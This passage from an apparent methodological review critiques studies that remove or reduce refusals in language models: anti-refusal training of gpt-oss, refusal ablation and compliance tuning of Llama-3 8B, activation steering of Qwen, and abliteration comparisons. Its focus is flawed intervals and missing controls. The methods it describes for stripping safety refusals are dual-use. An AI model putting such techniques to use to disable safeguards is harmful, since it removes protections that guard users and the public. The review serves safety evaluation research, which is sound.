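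The biology results can't show whether removing the refusals made the model less capable. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to anti-refusal training and a web browser, and the original model scored zero on the long written test because it refused to answer. Experts wrote one of the biology tests from laboratory procedures that can't be found online, so it is safe from contamination. But it has only 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

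The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so refusals don't affect its scores on them. Wallace and colleagues report that anti-refusal training gave no meaningful benefit on these tests. Further training on security puzzles slightly raised the score on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints, so the tests without hints can't show a loss of capability.

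To limit contamination in these tests, Wallace and colleagues kept the professional puzzles out of the training data and blocked websites that carried solutions. However, their intervals are too narrow. The paper reports them as 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%. They also leave out the noise from the choice of puzzles, because the calculation resamples the model's attempts at each puzzle but not the puzzles themselves.

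The only evidence about general ability is a one-sentence claim that the training can maintain performance on benchmarks such as GPQA. Without scores, a reader can't tell whether "maintain" covers a loss of two or three points. The scores in the model card can't serve as the missing baseline because they come from the released version of gpt-oss, and all the tests used a near-final version.

A small experiment by Arditi and colleagues shows what a before-and-after comparison can miss in compliance tuning. They removed refusals from Llama-3 8B by ablation and, separately, by tuning it on a small set of compliant answers that a different model had written. They then measured how badly each version predicted three kinds of text, where a lower number is better:

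| Text | Original | Refusal ablation | Compliance tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2.348 | 2.362 | 2.382 |
| A public set of instructions and answers | 1.912 | 1.944 | 1.626 |
| The original model's own answers | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.273 |

The largest change in the table is in the middle row, an apparent improvement from compliance tuning. Arditi and colleagues suspect that it appears because the answers in the public set resemble the writing of the model that supplied the training answers. If so, the change comes from writing style and has nothing to do with refusals.

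The bottom row probably contains the same effect in reverse. Tuning raised the loss by 0.078 and ablation by 0.018, but part of the tuning increase may be due to style, because a model that has learned another model's style will be worse at predicting its own earlier answers. A control run that tunes the model on harmless requests answered by the same outside model would show how much of the 0.078 comes from style. Arditi and colleagues didn't report benchmark scores for the tuned version, so we can't tell from this experiment which method reduces ability more.

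### A margin and a reversed edit

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) avoids some of these problems, although it aimed to reduce needless refusals rather than eliminate refusal. The researchers shifted Qwen3.5-4B by ten different amounts along a harm-related direction, which they call a "fear" axis. At each amount, they measured refusals of 1,319 harmless prompts that look toxic, refusals of 655 toxic prompts, how harmful the answers were, and instruction following on IFEval's 541 prompts.

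They then ran a non-inferiority test to check whether any loss was smaller than a stated margin. IFEval and refusals of toxic prompts passed, but the measure of harmful answers did not, because its upper bound fell outside the margin.

The researchers also applied the edit in reverse. At the study's registered dose, the original edit reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 2.9 percentage points. The reversed edit at the same dose raised them by 2.4 points and changed each of the other measures by no more than 1.1 points. If any disturbance of that size reduced refusals, both edits would have done so. As further evidence, at six times the registered dose, refusals of harmless prompts fell by 21.5 points, while refusals of toxic prompts fell by 4.1 points.

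A reversed edit works as a control for methods that add a vector to the activations, but not for ablation, which has no reverse. The edited model kept nearly all its refusals of toxic prompts, so its steady IFEval score is weak evidence about the capability cost of removing them. A study of full removal could use the same margin and range of doses.

### Two headline claims restated

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* concludes that "mathematical reasoning capabilities exhibit the highest sensitivity to abliteration interventions". Its design supports only the narrower claim that one refusal edit of Yi-1.5 9B lowered the model's strictly marked GSM8K score by about 19 points (±4), while two other edits of the same model had no measurable effect on that score. The most useful addition would be control edits to Yi that change the same layers by the same amounts as the damaging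 edit, but along random directions. If GSM8K again fell by far more than MMLU, arithmetic would be fragile under editing in general, and we wouldn't need to assume that it shares circuits with refusal.

Wallace and colleagues write that an attacker "could disable safety refusals without harming capabilities". Their evidence shows at most that OpenAI, after adjusting the training settings somewhat, produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe prompts and scored about as well as before on benchmarks such as GPQA. The study lacks a control run of reinforcement learning that rewards something unrelated to refusal, with the same length and the same effort spent on its settings. If that run raised the GPQA score by three points, an unchanged score after anti-refusal training would hide a three-point loss from removing refusals.

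A gain that large may be unlikely, since gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning and Wallace and colleagues did not expect more of it to change general ability much. The control is also less important for their purpose, because an attacker gets any incidental benefit of the training along with the loss of capability. It is necessary only when someone cites the result as evidence that refusals and capability are separate inside the model.
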